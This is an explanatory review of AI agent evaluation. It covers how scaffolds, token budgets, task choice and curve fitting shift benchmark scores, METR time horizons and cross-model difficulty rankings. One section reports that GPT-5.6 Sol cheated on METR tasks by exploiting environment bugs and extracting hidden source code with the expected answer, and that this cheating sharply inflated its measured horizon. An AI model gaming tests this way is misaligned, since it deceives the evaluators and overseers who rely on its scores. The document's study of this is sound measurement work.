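*Stop Comparing LLM Agents* cites larger gaps than the maximums of 11 and 15 points that Epoch AI found on SWE-bench Verified. They come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that runs agents on nine benchmarks. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software repair, and 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12% with the same change. Each drop is 17 of the 50 tasks, which is too large to attribute to chance.

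Scores vary even more among entries that teams submitted themselves. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found nine scaffolds built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The best solved 317 of 500 tasks and the worst 168, a gap of 29.8 percentage points. But teams choose when to submit, and some put far more work into a scaffold than others. One team submitted the same named scaffold with the same model three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The range therefore includes the effect of months of tuning, which a controlled comparison of finished products would not.

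The order of that team's scaffold and another, called Agentless, also reversed on the leaderboard between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the difference between their scores changed by 15.1 points. A fixed correction for scaffold quality could not recover a ranking of models from such entries.

The evidence from τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, is much weaker. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models with the benchmark's four scaffolds, and the average reward for one model changed by up to 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last under another. Each model attempted 15 tasks once with each scaffold, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. If a model had an independent 50% chance on every task, luck alone would produce an average gap of about 0.27 between the best and worst of four scaffolds. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which reduces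 the gap expected from luck, but 0.267 is the largest of three models' gaps, which makes a gap of that size more likely to occur by chance. The researchers treat these figures only as estimates because their tests found no significant effects.

### Small effects

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* has 642 tasks, so luck matters much less. Dan and colleagues gave each combination of model and scaffold one attempt per task. These are the success rates in percent:

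| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Most of the remaining variance was between attempts and was not explained by any factor.

The 0.3% share of variance makes the scaffold effect sound smaller than it is. Suppose a model solves 55% of tasks with one scaffold and 45% with another. The variance between scaffolds is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the total variance of single results is about 0.25, so the 10-point difference accounts for only 1% of the variance. Shares of variance in single results therefore can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 11 and 15 points.

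Scores near 100% also leave little room for an effect to appear. Inkling scored 7.5 points higher with OpenCode than with Pi. The same change in log-odds would raise a score of 50% to 67%, a gain as large as the biggest one Epoch AI found. Kimi K3's 1.7-point difference would be equivalent to about 14 points from the same starting score, although that estimate is based on a difference of 11 tasks. GLM-5.3's differences were small in both points and log-odds, and none was statistically significant.

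Vats and Golev found differences of only 0 to 8 points on tasks where the models scored between 38% and 50%, so ceiling effects can't explain every small difference. But with 50 tasks, most of their results are compatible with both no difference and a 10-point difference.

Differences in scaffold quality probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. The small effects come from comparisons between established coding scaffolds that all let a model read files, edit them and run tests. The large effects often come from comparing a specialised scaffold with a general one, or an early version with a tuned one. The kind of task may matter too. In software repair, the edited files preserve much of a model's progress even if the scaffold drops part of the record, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 the rules a model has discovered exist only in the text carried over to its next request.

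Whether scaffolds matter more than models depends on which models an evaluator compares. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* argues that scaffolds often matter as much as models, or more, when the models are similarly capable and the tasks are long. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model explained nine times as much variance as the scaffold, but most of the variance explained by the model came from Inkling, which is weaker than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Averaged over the scaffolds, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were only 0.9 points apart, about as much as switching scaffolds changed either model's score.

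### Whether two scaffolds rank models alike

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how well a model ranking carries over from one scaffold to another. Their main data were 29,923 attempts from HAL's nine benchmarks, with 54 models (counting each effort setting separately) and 13 scaffolds. They fitted a logistic model in which the log-odds of success depend on the task, the model, the scaffold and each pair of these. From this they calculated inter-scaffold reliability, by analogy with the agreement between two human graders:

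reliability = (V_M + V_TM/n) / (V_M + V_TM/n + V_MS + V_E/n)

- V_M is the variance between models in general ability.
- V_TM is the variance from models being better or worse at particular tasks.
- V_MS is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others.
- V_E is the remaining variation in single attempts, which is π²/3, or about 3.29, in a logistic model.
- n is the number of tasks.

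The formula gives the expected correlation between the models' scores under two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same n tasks. It omits a scaffold's average quality because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their ranking.

With invented values of V_M = 1, V_TM = 0.5, V_MS = 0.25 and 50 tasks, reliability is 1.01/1.33, or 0.76. If V_MS rises to 1, so that a good match with the scaffold matters as much as general ability, reliability falls to 0.49. Adding tasks then hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would raise reliability only to 0.50.

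The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers. The 95% intervals are wide (0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947) but don't overlap. A model's rank on Online-Mind2Web under one scaffold is therefore a poor predictor of its rank under another, even though that benchmark has 300 tasks and CORE-Bench Hard has only 45.

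Reliability can be low because the models are close in ability, even if the scaffolds don't differ much. In the invented example, if the models were closer in ability and V_M were 0.1 instead of 1, reliability would fall from 0.76 to 0.26 with the same scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues say that their figures apply to the models and scaffolds in the data and should be recalculated as new ones appear. Each benchmark also had only two or three scaffolds, typically a general one and one built for that benchmark, which is a small and unusual sample.

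The same leaderboards are very good at ranking complete systems, meaning a particular model with a particular scaffold. The reliability of those rankings was between 0.935 and 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models alone. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Hardy and colleagues also found that scaffolds can change which tasks a model solves without changing its average. Across the nine benchmarks, scaffolds varied in general quality about as much as models varied in general ability. But the variance from scaffolds suiting some tasks better than others was probably larger than the equivalent variance for models. The probability was 84%, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

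Vats and Golev's results fit this pattern. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK each had an overall pass rate of 50% with one model and 46% with the other. But on tasks that required writing a new program, OpenHands-SDK succeeded 69% of the time and OpenCode 38%. This gap is based on 16 attempts per scaffold and is the largest among eight task categories, so it may be partly due to chance.

### What this does to a difficulty gradient

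Two scaffolds with the same average can have different gradients, as in this invented example:

| Human time for the task | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | 90% | 80% |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 70% | 70% |
| Over 1 hour | 50% | 60% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

Scaffold Y might keep better records, which helps on long tasks, but it might also add overhead that causes mistakes on short ones. The score gap between short and long tasks is 40 points with scaffold X and 20 with scaffold Y.

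As with wording, scaffold effects unrelated to difficulty mostly cancel out in a large benchmark. A good search tool, for example, may help equally often on short and long tasks. Hardy and colleagues' variance estimate doesn't separate these effects from those that depend on difficulty, so it can't show whether changing the scaffold changes a difficulty gradient.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives some direct evidence, because it reports results separately for 51 hard tasks. Subtracting these from the totals gives Inkling's success rates on the other 591:

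| Scaffold | Other tasks | Hard tasks | Gap, points | Gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 94.1% | 62.7% | 31 | 2.24 |
| Pi | 87.8% | 41.2% | 47 | 2.33 |

The Pi scaffold lowered Inkling's score by 22 points on the hard tasks and by 6 on the others. This made the difficulty gradient much steeper in percentage points but barely changed it in log-odds, so Pi seems to have made both groups of tasks harder for Inkling by about the same amount. The result comes from one model and a small set of hard tasks, but it shows how a scaffold that is worse overall can make a model look especially weak on hard tasks.

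The difficulty measure can also depend on the scaffold. Dan and colleagues chose the hard tasks partly because several models had failed them. When an evaluator ranks tasks by such failures, the ranking reflects whatever the scaffold made difficult. The gradient will tend to look steeper with that scaffold than with a new one, since some tasks were hard only because of a missing tool or a short time limit.

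### A fixed scaffold or the strongest one

The International Network distinguishes between comparing models and finding out what a model can do. That distinction also applies to scaffolds, and it supports ARC Prize's decision to publish both kinds of score on its leaderboard, each clearly labeled.

A fixed scaffold removes differences in engineering effort between developers. For example, Williams and colleagues compared 11 models using only mini-SWE-agent. But a fixed scaffold can still favor some models. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning as they work, so a scaffold that discards it puts them at a disadvantage against models that write everything in visible notes. The resulting ranking is valid for that scaffold but may not hold for others.

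OpenAI advises people who compare models to rely on evaluations with retained reasoning and compaction, because its own products use those settings. This makes sense for a customer choosing between products but is less useful for judging which model is better, since each developer's model then runs with a different scaffold. On the main *SWE-Bench Pro V2* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Kimi K3 scored 97.5% in mini-swe-agent. Some of that 1.9-point lead may come from Claude Code, so Dan and colleagues report results for systems rather than models.

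For claims about capability, the strongest available scaffold is the better choice, because a model that fails with one scaffold might succeed with another. A success shows that the model can do the task with that scaffold's help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and later 38.3%, so the first score was poor evidence that it couldn't play them. Even 38.3% may not be Sol's limit, because OpenAI changed only two settings to get it.

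The amount of help the scaffold gives then matters. A program that retries requests and removes duplicates may be fine in a product, but not in a test of whether the model knows when to retry. ARC Prize faced a milder case when it ran Astra with a scaffold that let the model write and run code. Astra wrote its own maze solver for one game and a program to predict how guards would move. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no tools.

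Testing every model with several scaffolds would show how much a ranking depends on the choice of scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* recommends this instead of using a single fixed scaffold, along with counting how often pairs of models change places. By Hardy and colleagues' formula for ranking models, averaging over k scaffolds raises the highest possible reliability to V_M / (V_M + V_MS/k). If V_M and V_MS are equal, the maximum is 0.50 with one scaffold, 0.75 with three and 0.91 with ten.

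Such a grid is expensive, but an evaluator can save money by running fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each of HAL's nine benchmarks would rank models with a reliability of 0.71. This would cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. The savings could pay for testing several more scaffolds.

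## Task length as difficulty: time horizons and token budgets

METR's time horizon reduces a difficulty gradient to one number, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. The time horizon depends on the slope of the gradient, what counts as a success, and how many tokens the model may use.

### From human time to a horizon

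*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks that take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR measures the length of most tasks by paying professionals to do them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies mainly on expert estimates. The professionals know little about the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours.

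Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope per unit of the natural logarithm of human time, then:

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

Each task in a family of similar tasks has a weight of 1 divided by the square root of the family's size, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, and the model's chance of success can vary widely among two-hour tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

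### What the slope adds

On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. The log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to 0 over that range, or about 0.41 per doubling of task length. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, so its predicted log-odds are −0.70, a 33% chance of success.

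This gradient is shallow. If the model had a constant chance of a fatal error per minute of human work, like the error rate per move in the Tower of Hanoi calculation, then with the same 50% horizon it would succeed on 94% of 27-minute tasks and 10% of 16-hour ones. The fitted curve is probably flatter because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty for a model, as GPT-5's results suggest.

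The 50% horizon alone says nothing about the slope. These curves all cross 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes:

| Slope per doubling | 80% horizon | Success at 1 hour | Success at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12 min | 66% | 37% |
| 0.41 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 27 min | 71% | 33% |
| 0.60 | 58 min | 80% | 26% |
| 1.00 | 1 h 51 min | 91% | 15% |

Different slopes can also reverse a ranking. A model with a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 0.60 would have an 80% horizon of 36 minutes. Its 50% horizon would be shorter than Claude Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon would be longer.

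If all models shared one slope, the 80% horizon would be the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, and such reversals couldn't happen. Like Nguyen and Fithian, METR found that a shared slope predicted held-out results better than separate slopes.

### Corrections and curve fitting

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its software, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve slightly too flat. Removing most of the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons.

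A flatter curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon because most of the data come from tasks that the model usually solves. For example, if the curve has to pass through 80% success on one-hour tasks, it reaches 50% at about 5 hours with a slope of 0.60 per doubling, but at nearly 7 hours with a slope of 0.50.

For the same reason, a model can get a longer 50% horizon by failing easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed some tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR counted those failures as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so even a few make the fit much flatter.

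Failures on longer tasks can have the opposite effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled the curve down.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. This noise makes some short tasks look long and some long tasks look short, which flattens the gradient. It therefore tends to lower 80% horizons and raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, but the correction is so uncertain that the true effect could be close to zero.

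The choice of tasks matters more than any of these modelling choices, and often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Removing the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

Adding tasks can also change the estimated rate of progress. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite. Most new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

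The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the curve at the longest task lengths. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For the strongest models, the 50% horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the gradient.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

How METR scored cheating made a much larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its simple ReAct scaffold.

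The same set of attempts gave three different horizons:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The largest value is at least 24 times the smallest, and the upper limit of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left on several long tasks. All of Sol's attempts on those tasks must therefore have involved cheating, so whether Sol passed them depended only on how METR scored cheating. The estimated success rate on long tasks is therefore lower when cheating counts as failure than when it counts as success.

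METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. That makes sense for judging whether a model can do the work as specified, but it may understate the model's ability, because Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement.

METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Rewording a task without changing its correct answer could therefore change the model's measured time horizon by making cheating more or less likely. An evaluator could test this by running the same long tasks with and without an explicit reminder of what the rules forbid.

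### METR's scaffolds against commercial ones

Jurkovic, writing for METR (2026) in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, checked whether METR's own scaffolds were holding models back. He compared two pairs:

- Claude Opus 4.5 ran in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, and in Anthropic's Claude Code.
- GPT-5 ran in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and has other copies of the model rate them, and in OpenAI's Codex.

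To allow for the small number of tasks, he resampled the results many times and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Two equally good scaffolds would each win about half the time. The Codex result favors Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

These results agree with the small differences between established coding scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They are less informative about gradients because Jurkovic doesn't compare 80% horizons.

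Claude Code and Codex may also do better in their usual setting. GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work "if you want", although no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code sometimes followed its initial plan to the end and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again.

Jurkovic also checked the token budget, which was 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising near its limit, so he repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The horizon barely changed, which suggests that the original budget was large enough for this model and these tasks.

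### Budgets from thousands to millions of tokens

Other benchmarks often set much lower limits. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of raising them in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. They gave three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4) the same tasks in the same ReAct-style scaffold. Each model made ten attempts per task, and the scaffold summarised older text when the context became too long.

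A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of the ten attempts, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it confirmed only that the answer was saved. An attempt usually ended when the tokens ran out or when a separate language model judged the last few answers to be essentially the same. Attempts with feedback also ended at the first fully correct answer.

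The table gives the average gain from raising each benchmark's typical budget to the study's limit. Where typical budgets vary, the baseline is the highest one.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Study's limit, tokens | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 932,000 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 473,000 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
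| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on software tasks fit Jurkovic's result, because the starting budgets were already large. An evaluator who set a budget at the lower end of the typical range could miss much larger gains. HealthBench shows that a small budget isn't necessarily restrictive.

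The two large gains need more caution. FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems, so its gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems per model. On Humanity's Last Exam, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right. Allowing more answers after the first raised the success rate by 17.3 points, so part of the gain from more tokens came from more guesses. The gain from the larger budget was 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct and 8.3 points when it wasn't.

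The study also includes earlier results on 71 cybersecurity tasks from ten models, six of which weren't in the main experiment. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, as were all six models on TerminalBench at 10 million. Even the scores at these limits therefore don't show how well the models could do on those benchmarks.

### Why newer models gain more

On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving earlier than their successors, which mostly kept gaining from larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues looked at three possible sources of progress between generations:

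- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts.
- Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is how few output tokens it uses to solve them.

Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis (the main five plus the cybersecurity tasks) and were more reliable on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens on only four of the six. On the cybersecurity tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach and reliability improved mostly on harder tasks. Newer models therefore seem to gain more from large budgets mainly because they can use the extra tokens to solve problems that older models rarely solve.

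Part of that concentration follows from the study's measurements. The study defines difficulty by how often the same models solved a task, so older models already solved the easiest tasks and newer ones had little room to improve on them. The analysis of reach also uses percentage points, so it doesn't show whether the gradient became flatter in log-odds.

A separate comparison supports the idea that newer models use long attempts better. McFadyen and colleagues calculated how models would do if they divided the same total budget among ten shorter attempts, counting a success in any of them. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just six models and 12 problems.

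The study used one simple scaffold in its main experiment. A different scaffold might use the same tokens better and produce larger gains on benchmarks where scores improved little.

### How a low limit steepens a gradient

Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a limit cuts off more of the attempts that would have succeeded on them. Here is an invented example for an older and a newer model:

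| Task length | Older, large budget | Older, low limit | Newer, large budget | Newer, low limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 85% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Medium | 60% | 54% | 80% | 68% |
| Long | 30% | 24% | 70% | 28% |
| Short-to-long gap, points | 55 | 61 | 20 | 62 |
| Short-to-long gap, log-odds | 2.58 | 2.89 | 1.35 | 3.14 |

The older model loses little because it finishes most of the few long tasks it can solve quickly. The newer model can solve many more, but most of those solutions need more tokens than the limit allows, so its lead on long tasks shrinks from 40 points to 4.

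The low limit also makes the two gradients look alike. An evaluator who saw only those results might conclude that the gradient carries over from one model to the other, but the similarity comes mostly from the shared limit. With a large budget, the newer model's gradient is much flatter on both scales.

A low token limit can also exaggerate a newer model's lead. If both models can solve the same long tasks but the newer one needs fewer tokens, the older model will run out of tokens on more of them. McFadyen and colleagues found such efficiency gains on the cybersecurity tasks, TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench.

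Plotting success against tokens used would separate these cases, but McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of the 61 published sources they checked didn't even give a token budget. They recommend comparing generations over the same wide range of budgets and reporting the whole curve.

### Longer and less tidy tasks

In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five difficult tasks before the model's release. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another involved judging conceptual arguments.

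METR then extended its measurements in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that required judgment. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

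Longer tasks should make the far end of the curve less dependent on extrapolation. But if the longest tasks also tend to be the most open-ended, success rates will fall because of both length and open-endedness. In a curve fitted to task length, the whole drop would appear to come from length, and the slope would depend on how METR had combined the tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real research work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than projected from METR's chart.

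METR itself reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. A slower trend on real work is a good reason not to use METR's curve to predict the length of research project a model can complete. It doesn't show that the curve is wrong for METR's own tasks, since both the tasks and the standard of success differ.

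## Whether different model families find the same tasks hard

Two models can have the same time horizon and slope but fail different tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks in 87 open-source projects. Engineers who knew the projects wrote the tasks and kept their own solutions unpublished. Each model attempted every task five times and could earn partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that isn't statistically significant, but their scores on individual tasks correlated at only 0.42. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and Astra on six.

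Random variation between attempts explains little of the disagreement between the two models. With scores averaged over five attempts, it makes up roughly 6% of the variance in Opus 5.5's task scores and less than 2% in Astra's, so removing it would raise the correlation only to about 0.44. Two models with these averages, spreads and correlation should have about 16 large gaps, so the 14 found here aren't separate evidence of disagreement.

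The tools may explain more. Each model had the kind of tools its developer trains it to use. Astra typically took 33 steps per attempt, while Opus 5.5 took 160. Vrdoljak and colleagues accept that tool design could account for part of a gap between models and plan to rerun all seven models with one shared tool.

The correlation between two models' scores also depends on the range of tasks, and the final set contains only tasks that were hard for current frontier models. If the benchmark also had 100 easy tasks that both models always solved, the correlation over all 200 tasks would be 0.69.

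### One difficulty for every model

Evaluators who want a single scale of difficulty often use item response theory, which estimates the models' abilities and the items' difficulties from the same set of answers. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. This is the logistic curve that METR fits to human time, but with the slope fixed at 1.

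Because each item has only one difficulty, an item that is harder than another for one model has to be harder for all of them. When families disagree, the estimate is a compromise that depends on how many models of each family are in the pool. Suppose half of a benchmark's items are like item 1 below and half are like item 2:

| Models | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 from family A | 90% | 50% |
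| 10 from family B | 50% | 90% |
| All 40 | 80% | 60% |

Both families average 70%, so the Rasch model assigns all 40 models the same ability. It then predicts that each has an 80% chance of getting item 1 right and a 60% chance of getting item 2 right, which is the wrong order for family B. The difficulty values don't show this problem, so an evaluator has to estimate difficulties separately for each family or check the predictions family by family to find it.

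### Difficulty for models and for people

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied the Rasch model to stored answers from Hugging Face's leaderboard. For each of six benchmarks, they had answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 models and sorted the items into ten equal groups by difficulty.

These difficulties had little consistent correlation with human-based measures of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Answer length correlated with it at 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider hard.

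Much of this evidence is too indirect to support that conclusion, since the length of an answer doesn't measure how well people do. School grade levels and expert ratings are closer to human judgement, and on the science test ARC they had only weak positive correlations with model difficulty. But even those are opinions about the questions and don't show how many people answered them correctly.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had difficulty data from real students. They compared these with Rasch difficulties from 21 models:

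| Exam | Correlation | Questions that about 90% of models or more got right |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 0.13 | 75.6% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% |

The low figure for the medical exam is partly a ceiling effect. When every model answers every question, a question's Rasch difficulty depends only on how many models got it right. For three quarters of the medical questions, that number was 19, 20 or 21, so they share three difficulty values. A ranking with so many ties cannot follow the students' results closely. A pool of weaker models would give a fairer comparison.

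On tasks that models haven't mastered, what is hard for models can also differ from what is hard for people. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded children's short written answers. Some of the questions that people found easiest to grade were the hardest for the models, though the data cover only ten questions.

### Kinds of task and single tasks

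Models can agree with one another about which tasks are hard even when they match human difficulty poorly. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from four developers on conversations in which the final reply had to meet one to three requirements, such as starting each sentence with the last word of the previous sentence. A program checked the replies.

Xu and colleagues sorted the requirements into seven groups and, for each model, ranked the groups by how often the model met them. The median Spearman correlation between two models' rankings was 0.86, the same as between two otherwise identical rankings in which two groups two places apart have swapped positions. For every model, requirements about sentences were among the three hardest groups and requirements about ratios among the two easiest.

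Success also fell with the number of requirements for all 14 models. These are the results for one model from each developer:

| Model | One requirement | Three requirements | Gap, points | Gap, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 31.6% | 27.7 | 1.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 15.3% | 25.4 | 1.33 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.5% | 7.0% | 18.5 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 | 1.50 |

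Qwen's gradient is less than half as steep as Gemini's in percentage points, but slightly steeper in log-odds. The gaps for all 14 models lie between 0.99 and 1.66 in log-odds, and only 215 tasks have three requirements, so chance could explain most of the differences between models. Measured in log-odds, the gradient carried over between families quite well.

Some of this agreement is inevitable, however, because a reply passes only if it meets every requirement. Adding requirements therefore lowers any model's score unless the model never misses one. The share of individual requirements that models met hardly changed as the number of requirements rose. So different families could show the same gradient while missing different requirements.

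Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, a study from November, measured difficulty by how much reasoning a task takes. They tested five open models from three families on 12 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list, at ten sizes each:

1. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. The researchers cut that reasoning off at various points from 1,000 tokens upwards and ask for an answer each time.
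3. They plot accuracy against the logarithm of the token budget and find the area under the curve, scaled so that perfect accuracy throughout gives 1.
4. Complexity is 1 minus this area, so a task that needs a lot of reasoning, or that the model never solves, has a high complexity.

The average Spearman correlation between two models was 0.83. It was 0.91 and 0.92 for the two same-family pairs, and ranged from 0.76 to 0.87 for the eight pairs from different families. Two pairs is a small sample, but correlating the models' best accuracy on each task shows the same pattern, with 0.86 for both same-family pairs and an average of 0.73 for the others.

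Wu and colleagues then ranked 200 individual problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, and the average correlation fell to about 0.5. The rankings were also almost unrelated to the dataset's difficulty labels. Wu and colleagues call these labels human-annotated, but GPT-4o assigned them, so this result is only weak evidence about which problems people find hard.

Side by side, the results look like this:

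| Study | What the models' results ranked or scored | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Nine groups of rule-based tasks, such as baggage fees | 0.94 |
| Xu and colleagues | Seven groups of requirements | 0.86 (median) |
| Wu and colleagues | 12 algorithmic tasks at ten sizes | 0.83 |
| Wu and colleagues | 200 single mathematics problems | 0.51 |
| Vrdoljak and colleagues | 100 single programming tasks, two models | 0.42 |

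Difficulty correlates more strongly between models across kinds of task than across single items, because averaging removes much of the item-level variation. Suppose half of the variance in difficulty comes from the kind of task and is the same for two models, while the other half comes from quirks of single items that affect each model independently. The correlation between the two models over single items is then 0.5. Averaging 32 items of each kind, as Wu and colleagues did for each algorithmic task and size, raises it to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/32) = 0.97.

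A wide range of difficulty also raises agreement, as the 100 easy tasks added to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* did. Wu and colleagues' results can't separate this effect from that of averaging. Their lists ran from 10 to 100 elements, which probably gave the algorithmic tasks a wider range of difficulty than the single problems, and each single problem also provided much less data.

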